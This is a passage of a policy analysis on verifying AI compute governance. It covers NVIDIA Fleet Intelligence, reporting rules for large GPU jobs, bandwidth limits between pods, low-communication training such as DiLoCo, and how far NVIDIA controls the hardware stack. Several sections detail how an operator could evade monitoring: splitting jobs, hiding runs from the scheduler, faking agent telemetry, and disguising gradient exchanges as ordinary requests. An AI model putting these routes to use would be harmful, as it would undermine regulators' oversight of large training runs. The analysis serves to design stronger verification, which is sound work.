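Fleet Intelligence's agent only reads data, so it can't act on a GPU. In the original announcement, NVIDIA said that its GPUs contain no kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that if NVIDIA discovered smuggled GPUs in China through the service, it couldn't turn them off, though it might work out how they got there. Smugglers are also unlikely to install the agent.

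NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes a feature, added in version 1.3.0, that lets a customer share its fleet's data with another organisation, such as its cloud provider. NVIDIA built the feature for technical support, but a developer could presumably use it to give a regulator an account, which would show whatever data the developer's software agents sent.

A machine's location is less certain. The dashboard can group machines into "compute zones", but the customer creates the zones and assigns machines to them, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. A server in one country can therefore appear under another country's name.

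NVIDIA has worked on a stronger method. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated, but not released, optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of a request is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. NVIDIA's announcement of the general release doesn't list this feature.

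Even reliable locations would say little about clusters. Ten thousand GPUs in the same building could be training one model or serving 100 customers.

### Reporting a job of more than 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a government requires operators to report any job that uses more than 10,000 GPUs. A developer starts a training run on 140 NVL72 racks, or 10,080 GPUs. Each compute tray holds four GPUs, so the scheduler lists 2,520 trays under one job number. A short script can multiply the number of trays by four, check the total against the limit and send a report. A cooperative operator could probably set this up in a few days.

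The first difficulty is that a scheduler treats each submitted request as a separate job. The developer could split a training run into two requests for 70 racks each and let the two halves exchange gradients over the network. The scheduler would correctly list two jobs of 5,040 GPUs each, and the script wouldn't report either.

The rule could instead count the GPUs that exchange data. When GPUs form a group to do this, NCCL gives each a numbered place, so it always has the group's size. But a training run uses many overlapping groups. If each rack holds one replica, its 72 GPUs form one group. Each GPU also has to average its part of the gradient with the GPUs that hold the same part in the other 139 racks. The run therefore needs 140 groups of 72 and 72 groups of 140. No group is close to 10,000 GPUs, even though every GPU in the run affects every other. To find the run's true size, someone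 has to collect all the groups and join those that share members.

Switch measurements could help check whether two supposedly separate jobs are really one, because separate jobs shouldn't exchange terabytes after every training step. The simplest measurements count the data passing through each port but don't show where it goes, so the regulator would need records that list both ends of each exchange. The regulator would also have to allow for legitimate traffic, such as two jobs reading from the same storage.

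A threshold also gives operators a reason to stay just below it. A run on 138 racks uses 9,936 GPUs and takes only about 1.5% longer than one on 140, assuming equal efficiency. Counting GPU-hours as well would catch such runs. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory limit, without looking at the customer's code or data.

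Executive Order 14110 briefly set a US reporting rule based on the cluster instead of the job. It covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with networking above 100 Gb/s, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Reaching that speed takes about 40,000 Blackwell GPUs at the dense 16-bit speed used earlier, but only about 2,900 Rubin GPUs with 4-bit numbers. A cluster rule is harder to avoid by splitting jobs, but it also covers operators who never train a large model.

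### What an administrator could falsify

No independent party signs the report in this example. The scheduler stores its records in a database on the operator's machines, and the script reads that database. The operator could sign the finished report with a company key. This would prove who made the claim and might make lying a crime, but the number could still be wrong. Only the GPUs' attestation carries a signature that the operator can't produce.

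| Item in the report | Where it comes from | Signed by the device? | What an administrator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU identity and firmware | GPU attestation | Yes | Leave GPUs out |
| GPUs in the job | Scheduler | No | Split the job, edit the record or start the job outside the scheduler |
| GPU activity | DCGM or a monitoring agent | No | Switch off or change the measurements |
| Network layout | Topology interface | No | Supply a false or incomplete map |
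| Location | Label chosen by the operator | No | Enter another location |

An administrator can hide a large training run from the scheduler without hacking it, by marking 2,520 trays as under maintenance and starting the training program on them directly. The scheduler would show the trays as unavailable while they ran the largest job in the building.

An operator could also use Fleet Intelligence's settings to avoid monitoring. NVIDIA's *Configuration* shows how an administrator can stop the agent from sending measurements, turn off attestation, or exclude NVLink and InfiniBand from monitoring. NVIDIA's *Usage* gives a single command that disconnects a server from the service. These options are reasonable in a voluntary product, and a regulator could treat a missing report as suspicious.

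False measurements would be harder to spot than missing ones. NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone inspect or modify it. Customers can check what the agent sends to NVIDIA, but an operator can write a version that reports 5% utilisation on a GPU running at full power. A regulator might catch this by comparing the reports with the building's electricity use, if that is measured by a meter the operator can't adjust.

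### Telling training from other work

A regulator who can't trust job records might try to recognise training from its effects. A cloud provider could have the same problem. NVIDIA's requirements call for monitoring that doesn't depend on the customer's scheduler or on software inside the customer's workload, so a provider that follows them can count the GPUs a customer has rented but may not have a list of the customer's jobs.

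Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using measurements such as power, network traffic, memory bandwidth and processor utilization. The classifiers' training data includes a dataset from MIT's Supercloud, an academic computing system whose users had no reason to disguise their work.

A classifier with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the workloads it flags if large training runs are rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are training runs it cares about, and the classifier mislabels 5% of those runs and 5% of the other workloads. It would find 95 of the runs but also flag 495 other workloads, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The flags could still help the regulator decide where to ask questions, but they would be a poor basis for shutting anything down.

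Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against operators who try to evade them, according to Ansari, and accuracy falls when an operator spreads training across several providers. An operator could also slow the training run, add other work to change its pattern, or alter the measurements before the classifier receives them.

### Cooperative and hostile operators

Reporting works best when the reporting party gains little from a false report, as is often the case for cloud providers. A provider needs accurate records to bill its customers, and NVIDIA's requirements allow an error of only 0.1% a month for dedicated GPUs. If a customer secretly uses 10,080 GPUs for training, the provider has already charged for them. Ansari rates the use of such records as deployable now. However, each provider has only its own records, so a customer could rent 5,040 GPUs from each of two companies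 without either seeing the total.

No outside party keeps billing records for a developer that owns its data centre. The developer's reports may still be honest, because it wants a good relationship with the regulator or because lying would require help from too many employees. NVIDIA's requirements would also make secret changes harder, since staff actions must appear in audit logs and high-risk actions need approval from two people, except in emergencies. These controls work well against one dishonest engineer. They are much weaker if the company's leadership orders the change, though every extra person involved is another possible whistleblower. The requirements also let providers delete ordinary audit logs after 30 days. A frontier training run can last 100 days, so its early logs could be deleted before it ends.

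The software offers almost no enforcement against a hostile operator, such as a government hiding a military project. An administrator can remove a maximum job size from the scheduler as easily as set one. Cooperative reporting could also break down if companies or countries begin to suspect one another. O'Gara and colleagues warn that organisations may all race ahead when they fear their competitors are breaking the rules, and argue that verifiable reports could prevent this. The software's reports don't provide that reassurance because an administrator can edit them.

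### Whether attestation closes the gap

Fleet Intelligence's attestation can confirm that a GPU is genuine and that its firmware is approved, but it does not currently verify the utilisation figures reported alongside that result, which come from an agent on the server. A modified agent can therefore send false figures about a GPU's activity while the GPU passes its daily check.

A regulator could extend attestation to the server's software. NVIDIA already requires secure boot and a security chip in every system, so an outsider could check that the server had loaded an approved operating system and an unmodified agent. Someone would have to approve a new set of hashes after every update, possibly several times a month in a large data centre. The operator could still split a job in two or start it outside the scheduler, and the approved software's reports would then be accurate but misleading.

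The GPU's signed firmware would be a better place for the count. Each GPU could keep a list of the GPUs it had exchanged data with and sign the list every hour. A verifier could then join the lists that overlapped and find all 10,080 GPUs in the run, however many jobs the scheduler showed. If the operator withheld one GPU's list, that GPU would still appear in its partners' lists. To hide the run, the operator would have to withhold all 10,080 lists, and a regulator with a register of the operator's GPUs would notice they were missing.

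NVIDIA's GPUs don't offer anything like this yet. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its operations and its NVLink traffic, but the counters exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Of three approaches to on-chip metering, Ansari considers adapting these counters the weakest against a hostile operator. Enforcing this rule also requires knowing which GPUs exchange data with each other, and the counters measure only how much data each GPU exchanges.

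The lists would be hardest to produce for traffic between racks, where a GPU's data passes through network cards and the operator assigns the addresses. An operator could also send gradients through an ordinary server, so that each GPU listed only the server and not the GPUs beyond it. To prevent this, the GPUs would have to authenticate one another across the whole network, and the servers and switches between them would have to be part of the scheme. Once NVIDIA had built this, it would have most of what it needs to limit cluster size as well as report it.

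## Whether limiting bandwidth would stop a frontier training run

Limiting the bandwidth between pods is simpler than recording which GPUs have exchanged data. A strict limit would stop a conventional frontier training run. It is less certain to stop low-communication training, and it might barely slow reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference.

The idea depends on training pods sending out much more data, as gradients, than inference pods send out as text. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through an example with pods of 128 GPUs, the number that held one replica of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model for most of its pretraining. On assumptions chosen to make the gap look small, each pod needs about 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s) for training and about 0.085 MB/s for inference. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit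 per second, or 0.125 MB/s, which is slightly more than inference needs and about 100 times less than training needs. They accept that training would still be possible, but want it to take so long that nobody would try it.

This is slow even compared with the internet. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, puts typical bandwidth at over 200 gigabits per second within an InfiniBand cluster and as little as hundreds of megabits per second between distant sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that about 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case someone hides a wireless device inside.

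### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin monitored two servers joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Each server had two A100s, an NVIDIA GPU two generations older than Blackwell. The researchers trained two small language models, then ran separate inference jobs that generated text, images and video.

| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2,000–3,000 MB/s |
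| Low-communication training, during an exchange | 150–200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Up to 0.7 MB/s |
| Text generation | About 0.01 MB/s |

Video generation used less bandwidth than image generation, because each video took longer to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s. All three kinds of inference stayed under that limit once the model had loaded, while conventional training exceeded it by a factor of at least 2,000. Part of that gap came from the training software, which split the model across both servers and made them exchange parameters as well as gradients.

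The researchers also tried to evade their own limit using DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). The two servers each trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps before combining their changes. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a spike.

An operator could avoid the spikes by sending the data more slowly. The conventional run would have needed about 5,000 seconds to send 10 terabytes at 2,000 MB/s. If the DiLoCo run took a similar time, its average traffic was about 20 MB/s, or 20 times the limit. Even perfectly smooth traffic would then have exceeded the limit, though by much less than the spikes did.

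The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so an operator could also try to fit short bursts between readings. A second alert addressed this by adding up the traffic and triggering when it reached 2 gigabytes in an hour. A device that physically capped the speed would limit these bursts too. But the operator controlled the whole prototype, including the software that took the readings.

The cluster was also very small and had no NVLink. The GPUs within each server communicated at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of what NVLink would have provided. Production systems often spread one inference replica across dozens of GPUs in several servers. A bandwidth limit between those servers would severely slow legitimate inference, so the pod has to be large enough to contain a whole replica.

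Larger pods narrow the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference. A rack of 72 GPUs serves more users than a two-GPU server, so it has to send more answers, but the gradient of a given model stays the same size. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack generating text could need 1.4 MB/s at two bytes per token, which is above their limit. If a regulator scaled the limit with the number of GPUs, a rack would get 36 MB/s.

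### The arithmetic for a large model

The same limit has a much greater effect on a large model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its gradient takes up 1.342 terabytes, and a pod limited to 1 MB/s would need about 15.5 days to send it once. Conventional training sends the gradient after every step, perhaps every 10 seconds. At 1 MB/s, the pod could complete only six exchanges in 100 days.

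DiLoCo greatly reduces the bandwidth requirement. If the replicas exchange data every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, each needs to send about 270 MB/s. Compressing the data to use fewer bits per parameter can reduce this further. The table compares each replica's average outgoing rate with two possible limits. The higher limit, 125 MB/s, is the 1 Gb/s cap that Lucid Computing recommends for a rack.

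| How replicas exchange data | Rate needed | Compared with 1 MB/s | Compared with 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per parameter | 134,000 MB/s | 134,000 times too high | 1,070 times too high |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 268 MB/s | 268 times too high | 2.1 times too high |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 67 MB/s | 67 times too high | Within the limit |
| Every 500 steps, 1 bit | 17 MB/s | 17 times too high | Within the limit |

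The last row is speculative. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress a model to about one bit per parameter before stealing it. The thief could repair the damage afterwards with more training, but an operator who compressed every exchange this heavily might have to repair the model repeatedly, which would use up much of the time saved.

The table also shows that the protection depends heavily on the exact limit. At 1 MB/s, a developer who combined DiLoCo with extreme compression would still need to cut communication by another factor of 17. At 36 MB/s, the scaled-up limit for a rack, four-bit exchanges would need less than twice the permitted bandwidth. A regulator that chose a generous limit to accommodate image generation could give up most of the protection.

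A strict limit also makes it slow to load a model. At one byte per parameter, the 671-billion-parameter model takes up 671 gigabytes and would need nearly eight days to load at 1 MB/s. Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days at Scher and Thiergart's lower limit, assuming two bytes per parameter. They suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows a fast connection, such as once every 48 hours.

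If the switch opened the connection in both directions, the replicas could use it to exchange gradients. They would train separately for 48 hours, or about 17,000 steps of 10 seconds, and then combine their changes at full speed. This is far more than the 500 steps in the experiment, and the replicas might drift too far apart for the average to be useful. Opening the fast connection only to incoming data would avoid the risk of such an exchange, because the operator would still need 15.5 days to send out an uncompressed gradient.

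### The H800 precedent

The United States has already tried restricting chip exports based on interconnect speed. Its October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded both a computing threshold and a total data transfer rate of 600 GB/s. NVIDIA responded by designing the H800 for China, essentially an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 performed AI calculations at about the same speed as the H100.

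DeepSeek trained its V3 model, on which R1 is based, with 2,048 H800s. Training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on the full cluster, according to the company's December 2024 technical report. DeepSeek's engineers adapted their software to the slower links by sending each token to GPUs in at most four servers, reserving 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for communication, and scheduling the work so that the GPUs could compute while data were moving.

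By then the US government had abandoned the interconnect threshold. In October 2023, it switched to measuring a chip's computing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's size, which brought the H800 under the controls. Chip designers had been able to comply with the original rule by changing one specification, without reducing the chip's computing power.

DeepSeek trained one of the strongest models of its time under a rule limiting interconnect bandwidth, which is the best real-world evidence against such limits. But the rule was very mild. It cut NVLink bandwidth by a little over half and left the InfiniBand connections between DeepSeek's servers at their usual 400 Gb/s per GPU. A limit of 1 MB/s on an eight-GPU server would be 400,000 times slower than that server's combined InfiniBand connections.

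The effect of a bandwidth limit depends on the size of the cut. Suppose each training step needs 10 seconds of computation and 2 seconds of communication. If the software does both at once, the step takes 10 seconds. Halving the bandwidth raises the communication time to 4 seconds, but the step still takes 10. Cutting the bandwidth a thousandfold raises the communication time to 2,000 seconds, and the GPUs sit idle for nearly all of it. Better scheduling can fully hide the communication time only if it's no longer than the computation time.

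*RAPID-LLM* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations of Llama 3.1 405B training. Halving each server's bandwidth from 400 to 200 GB/s made no noticeable difference on clusters of up to 2,048 GPUs, as long as the developer divided the work well. On 4,096 GPUs, the same cut made training take 1.64 times as long. The simulations kept the total data per step constant, so each GPU in the larger cluster had less computation to overlap with communication.

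A developer can respond to a mild cut in bandwidth with better engineering, as DeepSeek did, but after a thousandfold cut it has to find a way to train with far less communication.

### How far low-communication training has come

DiLoCo uses two optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters. Each replica of the model uses an inner optimiser to train on its own data for a set number of steps, then subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The replicas average these differences, and an outer optimiser uses the average in place of a gradient to update a shared model. Every replica then continues training from that model. If the replicas exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step, they send about 500 times less.

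A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. This spreads out the traffic, so an operator could avoid the spikes that revealed the DiLoCo run in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. The replicas can also keep training while a fragment is in transit.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, April 2026) describes a method in which the replicas no longer wait for one another. Each sends its fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and returns the result. This program runs on ordinary processors, so a regulator that registered only GPUs would miss the machine connecting the replicas.

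The team compared this method with conventional training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and found similar performance at every size. In a longer test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% with conventional training. The method needed about one-hundredth of the bandwidth. Results were similar for mixture-of-experts models that used up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

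Google developed the method mainly for reliability. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, conventional training spent 58% of its time on useful work. Dividing the cluster into eight independent replicas raised this to 88%. The team also trained one model on a mixture of two generations of Google's TPUs. Companies want to be able to train on unreliable, mismatched and widely separated hardware, so low-communication training will probably keep improving whether or not anyone limits bandwidth.

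These results fall far short of showing that a frontier model could be trained under a strict bandwidth limit. In the experiments, the replicas exchanged the whole model every 24 steps. At that interval, the 671-billion-parameter model would need about 5,600 MB/s at 16 bits per parameter. The model trained on a trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²² operations, about 1/3,300 of California's threshold for a frontier model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which tests another variant on models of up to a billion parameters, describes DiLoCo's exchanges as bandwidth-heavy.

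The experiments also used far fewer replicas than a frontier run might need. Google's main experiments used eight, and a test of adding spare computers used up to 16. The earlier example of a frontier run needs 804 if each pod is one Blackwell rack. Adding replicas means processing more data before each shared update, and beyond some point the extra data improves the model less.

The largest runs over ordinary connections have come from outside the leading labs. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says that in July 2025 it trained a model with 107 billion parameters over 1 Gb/s links, using technology it developed with China Mobile. It claims that its method communicates 357 times more efficiently than standard all-reduce. The company made these claims in a press release arguing that it had beaten a competitor. The parameter count also doesn't show how much the model was trained. In March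 2026, the company began retraining the model in public.

The competing model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and came from 70 contributors. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, also describes how the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of different GPUs, including some made for gaming.

In a smaller but better-documented test, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2–5 Gb/s. These speeds are slow for a data centre, but they are 250 to 625 times the 1 MB/s limit and only two to five times the 1 Gb/s cap that Lucid recommends. Today's low-communication methods are therefore a much greater threat to Lucid's cap than to the stricter limits.

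### Traffic shaping

Lucid Computing's traffic-shaping design combines a bandwidth cap with a limit on pod size. It divides a data centre into pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest model the rules allow. The example pod is a GB200 rack serving a 6-trillion-parameter model, which is Lucid's estimate of a current frontier model's size. A device at the edge of each pod caps traffic at 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute.

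Pods can't contact one another directly. A router sends each incoming request to a pod chosen at random from a group of at least 100. The pods can only answer requests, so web searches and code that a model asks for have to run on outside machines. Cameras, locked enclosures and spot inspections would stop the operator from adding another connection.

Lucid aims to prevent anyone from training a model much larger than the ones the pods serve. It considers a model with 60 trillion parameters. Training needs more memory than inference because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each parameter. At eight bytes per parameter, training this model would take 480 terabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, or 30.5 terabytes including CPU memory, so one replica would take up at least 16 racks.

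DiLoCo can't help with the traffic between those 16 racks. Each would hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next, and every token would have to go through all of them. Lucid's lower estimate of the slowdown comes from this traffic:

1. Without a cap, each rack's share of the work is about 12,000 tokens a second.
2. Each token crosses the 15 boundaries between racks twice, once forwards and once backwards. Each crossing carries about 32 kilobytes, for a total of nearly a megabyte per token.
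3. At 125 MB/s, each rack can therefore handle about 127 tokens a second, or 94 times fewer than before.
4. Only one rack in 16 has the layers needed next, and the router picks racks at random. On average, the operator has to send the data 16 times, which makes training about 1,500 times slower.
5. If the operator can compress the data to a quarter of its size, the slowdown falls to about 370 times.

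Lucid rounds this down to its headline figure of 350. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 10,000 racks about four years.

The figure depends heavily on which racks share a router. If an operator could put all the racks holding the same layers behind one router, random delivery within the group would do no harm, and the slowdown could fall to about 25 times. Lucid therefore proposes that auditors regularly reassign racks to routers at random. After each change, an operator would need 30–70 hours to move the training data back to where it was useful.

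Nobody has built or attacked the complete design. Lucid says an AI research tool generated the appendix containing these estimates. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, but the result depends on assumptions about how a developer would train the model.

More importantly, the 350-fold slowdown applies only to a model too large for one pod. At eight bytes per parameter, the 671-billion-parameter model needs about 5.4 terabytes of memory and fits easily in a GB200 rack. An operator could train a copy in each rack and use DiLoCo to synchronize the copies. If the racks exchanged four-bit updates every 500 steps, each would need to send 67 MB/s, about half of Lucid's cap.

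The random router wouldn't prevent this either, because every rack in DiLoCo needs the same average, whereas a pipeline has to send data to a particular rack. A program outside the pods could collect each rack's changes, average them and send the result back in pieces, each useful to whichever rack received it. The operator could disguise the pieces as ordinary requests, because Lucid's design doesn't inspect request contents.

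Lucid acknowledges that the design protects less well against training smaller models, which matters because a developer can improve a model by training it on more data without making it larger. The obstacle would be getting hundreds of replicas to work together, which DiLoCo's developers haven't yet shown at this scale.

A separate limit on outgoing traffic would help. Lucid estimates that a rack needs to send only 1–2 MB/s for text, or about 10 MB/s for applications that return long lists of numbers. It sets the cap at 125 MB/s mainly to leave room for incoming images. If the regulator kept that cap for incoming data but allowed only 10 MB/s out, four-bit DiLoCo would need nearly seven times the permitted outgoing bandwidth. With a 2 MB/s limit for text-only racks, it would need more than 30 times the permitted amount. Scher and Thiergart also recommend setting separate limits for incoming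 and outgoing traffic, based on each pod's intended use.

### Reinforcement learning

Bandwidth limits work best against pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Generating the attempts, which is inference, often takes most of the computation.

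An operator could divide this work to suit a limited network by having hundreds of pods generate attempts and send the text to one pod that updates the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate outgoing traffic of 1.4 MB/s per rack, which would be the same whether the text went to customers or to the training program. A random router wouldn't interfere much, because any pod with the current model can attempt any problem.

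The operator would then have to send the updated model back to the other pods. The training pod would take nearly eight days to send all 671 gigabytes at 1 MB/s, but only about an hour and a half at Lucid's cap. Long delays matter because attempts made with an outdated version of the model are less useful. The fast incoming connection for loading models would help the pods receiving the update but not the pod sending it.

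A developer can make the update much smaller with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If these amounted to 1% of the model, an update would be 13.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The training pod could send that in under four hours, even at 1 MB/s. But the pod would still have to train on everything the other pods produced, so one rack could become a bottleneck.

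Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they warn that bandwidth limits may not work against either. Lucid also excludes reinforcement learning within one pod from its claims and would leave it to a later system based on network taps. A regulator that relied only on a bandwidth limit might stop a developer from pretraining a new model but still allow it to make an existing one much more capable.

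### Training across several sites

O'Gara and colleagues report that developers are strongly interested in combining several smaller clusters in different places. They expect this to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens chip licences or location checks, because it makes the size of the effective cluster hard to determine.

Developers can train a model across sites without low-communication methods. According to Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models, the company trained the largest one across several data centres and kept the replicas synchronised throughout. Google could do this because it had very fast private connections between the sites. A regulator could find and limit connections like these, but a developer using DiLoCo would need much less bandwidth.

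A bandwidth limit has to apply to each pod, where legitimate traffic is small enough for gradients to stand out. A limit on each building's external connection wouldn't be enough. By Cankaya's estimate, a data centre serving users with 200,000 GPUs would legitimately send about 600 Gb/s. Google DeepMind needed no more than 5 Gb/s to train its 12-billion-parameter model across four regions, so similar traffic could easily pass as part of the building's normal output.

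### Training inside one pod

A bandwidth limit has no effect on training that stays within a pod, and developers can do a growing amount of training there. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, is training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 GB200 racks and should take about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 1 December as the expected end of pretraining.

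That is about 1/37 of the computation in California's frontier threshold, but close to the amount DeepSeek used for V3. At Marin's planned speed, a single GB200 rack would take nearly three years to do the same work. A Vera Rubin rack using 8-bit numbers could do it in about two months if it ran at 40% of peak speed, as assumed in the earlier examples. It also has enough memory for the whole training job.

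A regulator could respond by making the pods smaller, but they must still be large enough to serve the models that people are allowed to use. Lucid estimates that a current frontier model takes up 6 of the 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory in a GB200 rack, and the rack needs much of the rest for the conversations it is handling. Half a rack would barely hold the model. With today's hardware, any pod that can serve a frontier model efficiently can also train a smaller one without sending gradients outside the pod.

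## What Nvidia's control of the whole stack makes easier, and what it leaves out

A limit on bandwidth or cluster size works only if it applies to every fast connection out of a pod. In an NVL72 rack, that could mean changing the GPUs or NVLink switches, the network cards, the DPUs and the software that configures them. Nvidia makes all of these, so a regulator might need an agreement with only one company, instead of having to get a different maker for each part to agree on a design.

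### The case for integration

The argument depends on the claims that Nvidia designs all the important parts, signs their firmware, could give them a common identity scheme, and can ship changes every year.

NVIDIA offers GPUs, CPUs, network cards, DPUs, switches and Mission Control as parts of one platform. This range is well documented, but it is only an inference that the parts are easy to change together. Much of the networking business came from Mellanox, an Israeli company that NVIDIA bought in 2020, and a network card still has different firmware from a GPU.

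NVIDIA also signs the firmware for much of this equipment and supplies the values that outsiders use to check it. It could therefore add a rule to a card's firmware without another company's permission. But a rule covering the whole cluster would take several engineering projects, even if one executive could order them all.

The common identity scheme is mostly hypothetical. NVIDIA's GPUs, NVLink switches and recent network cards can already prove that they are genuine. But to enforce a cluster limit, a GPU would have to check the identity of a GPU in another rack before exchanging data with it. NVIDIA has some of the certificates needed for this, but would have to add the checks.

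A control built into a new Nvidia rack could reach major buyers soon after launch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Vera Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments, almost a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue. The largest cloud companies had the systems in production in about a month. But engineers begin designing a chip years before it ships, so a feature agreed today would probably miss the next generation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware would take one to four years, even if the manufacturer cooperates.

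NVIDIA has tried a restriction like this before. In February 2021, it released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA coordinated the limit across the card's driver, firmware and chip, which it said checked one another to stop owners from removing it. Weeks later, the company accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit for many owners.

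### NVIDIA GPUs on other companies' networks

The case for governing AI through NVIDIA's integrated stack is strongest for clusters that use only NVIDIA equipment, but many of the largest buyers mix suppliers. Amazon rents out GB200 racks with 72 GPUs in one NVLink domain, but connects the racks through its own Elastic Fabric Adapter, which runs on Amazon's Nitro cards. Each GPU gets 400 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth, the same as in NVIDIA's version. A limit in NVIDIA's network card firmware would not affect these clusters, because gradients would travel between racks through Amazon's cards.

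Meta has shown that NVIDIA's switches aren't necessary for a frontier run either. In 2024, it described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each. One used NVIDIA's InfiniBand, and the other used Ethernet switches, some from Arista and some designed by Meta. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, on the Ethernet cluster and reported no network bottleneck.

NVIDIA's networking sales are nonetheless large and growing fast. Barchart's *Nvidia Just Claimed a New AI Crown* puts them at $14.8 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2026, triple the figure a year earlier and about a fifth of data-centre revenue. NVIDIA's total data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If networking had kept the same share, it would have brought in about $21 billion.

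The research firm IDC estimates that NVIDIA had 21.5% of data-centre Ethernet switch revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from less than 4% two years earlier, according to Financial Express' *Why Nvidia’s biggest AI win this year*. That made NVIDIA the largest supplier, just ahead of Arista, which had 20.7% according to *NVIDIA-Aktie im Blick* (Maier, 2026). Cisco led the wider Ethernet switch market, which includes offices and other buildings, with 29.3%. *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches* (Liang, 2026) also lists Huawei and HPE among the competitors, and Broadcom as a major supplier of switch chips.

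Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has claimed that Spectrum-X is bigger than all its Ethernet networking rivals combined. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure of 21.5% unless he was counting something else, such as network cards and cables, or only networks built for AI. IDC's figure excludes InfiniBand and includes data centres with no AI chips, so we can't tell from either source how many NVIDIA GPUs connect through NVIDIA switches.

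Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the October quarter. They are also the companies most able to design their own networks. Some use NVIDIA's networking equipment, but a regulator can't assume that a large order of NVIDIA's GPUs comes with its switches or even its network cards.

### A GB300 cluster with Cisco switches

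A reference design from Cisco (2026) shows how much NVIDIA still controls when another company supplies the network. It uses Cisco switches to connect 2 to 16 GB300 NVL72 racks built by Supermicro. The table shows the largest version, with two parallel networks between the racks so that one failure doesn't disconnect a GPU.

| Component | Supplier | Number for 1,152 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | NVIDIA | 1,152 |
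| CPUs in the compute trays | NVIDIA | 576 |
| NVLink switch trays | NVIDIA | 144 |
| Scale-out network cards | NVIDIA | 1,152 |
| DPUs in the compute trays | NVIDIA | 288 |
| Switches between racks | Cisco, with a choice of Cisco or NVIDIA chips | 82 |
| Switches for storage, users and management | Cisco, with Cisco chips | 17 |
| Rack and NVLink management software | NVIDIA | – |
| Network controller | Cisco | – |

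The switch counts exclude two small switches in each rack that mainly carry management traffic.

NVIDIA therefore controls both ends of every connection between GPUs, while Cisco controls the switches in between. Apart from NVLink and the slow management ports, every route out of a tray passes through an NVIDIA network card or DPU. If NVIDIA built a bandwidth limit into both the cards and the DPUs, it would apply whichever switches the buyer chose.

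A limit in the switches would need Cisco's cooperation, even if the switches used NVIDIA chips. In the two-rack version, each rack connects to eight leaf switches on the scale-out network, and Cisco's controller sets the configuration and software version of all of them. The buyer can choose a switch with NVIDIA's Spectrum-4 chip, but Cisco builds that switch too, and the same controller manages it.

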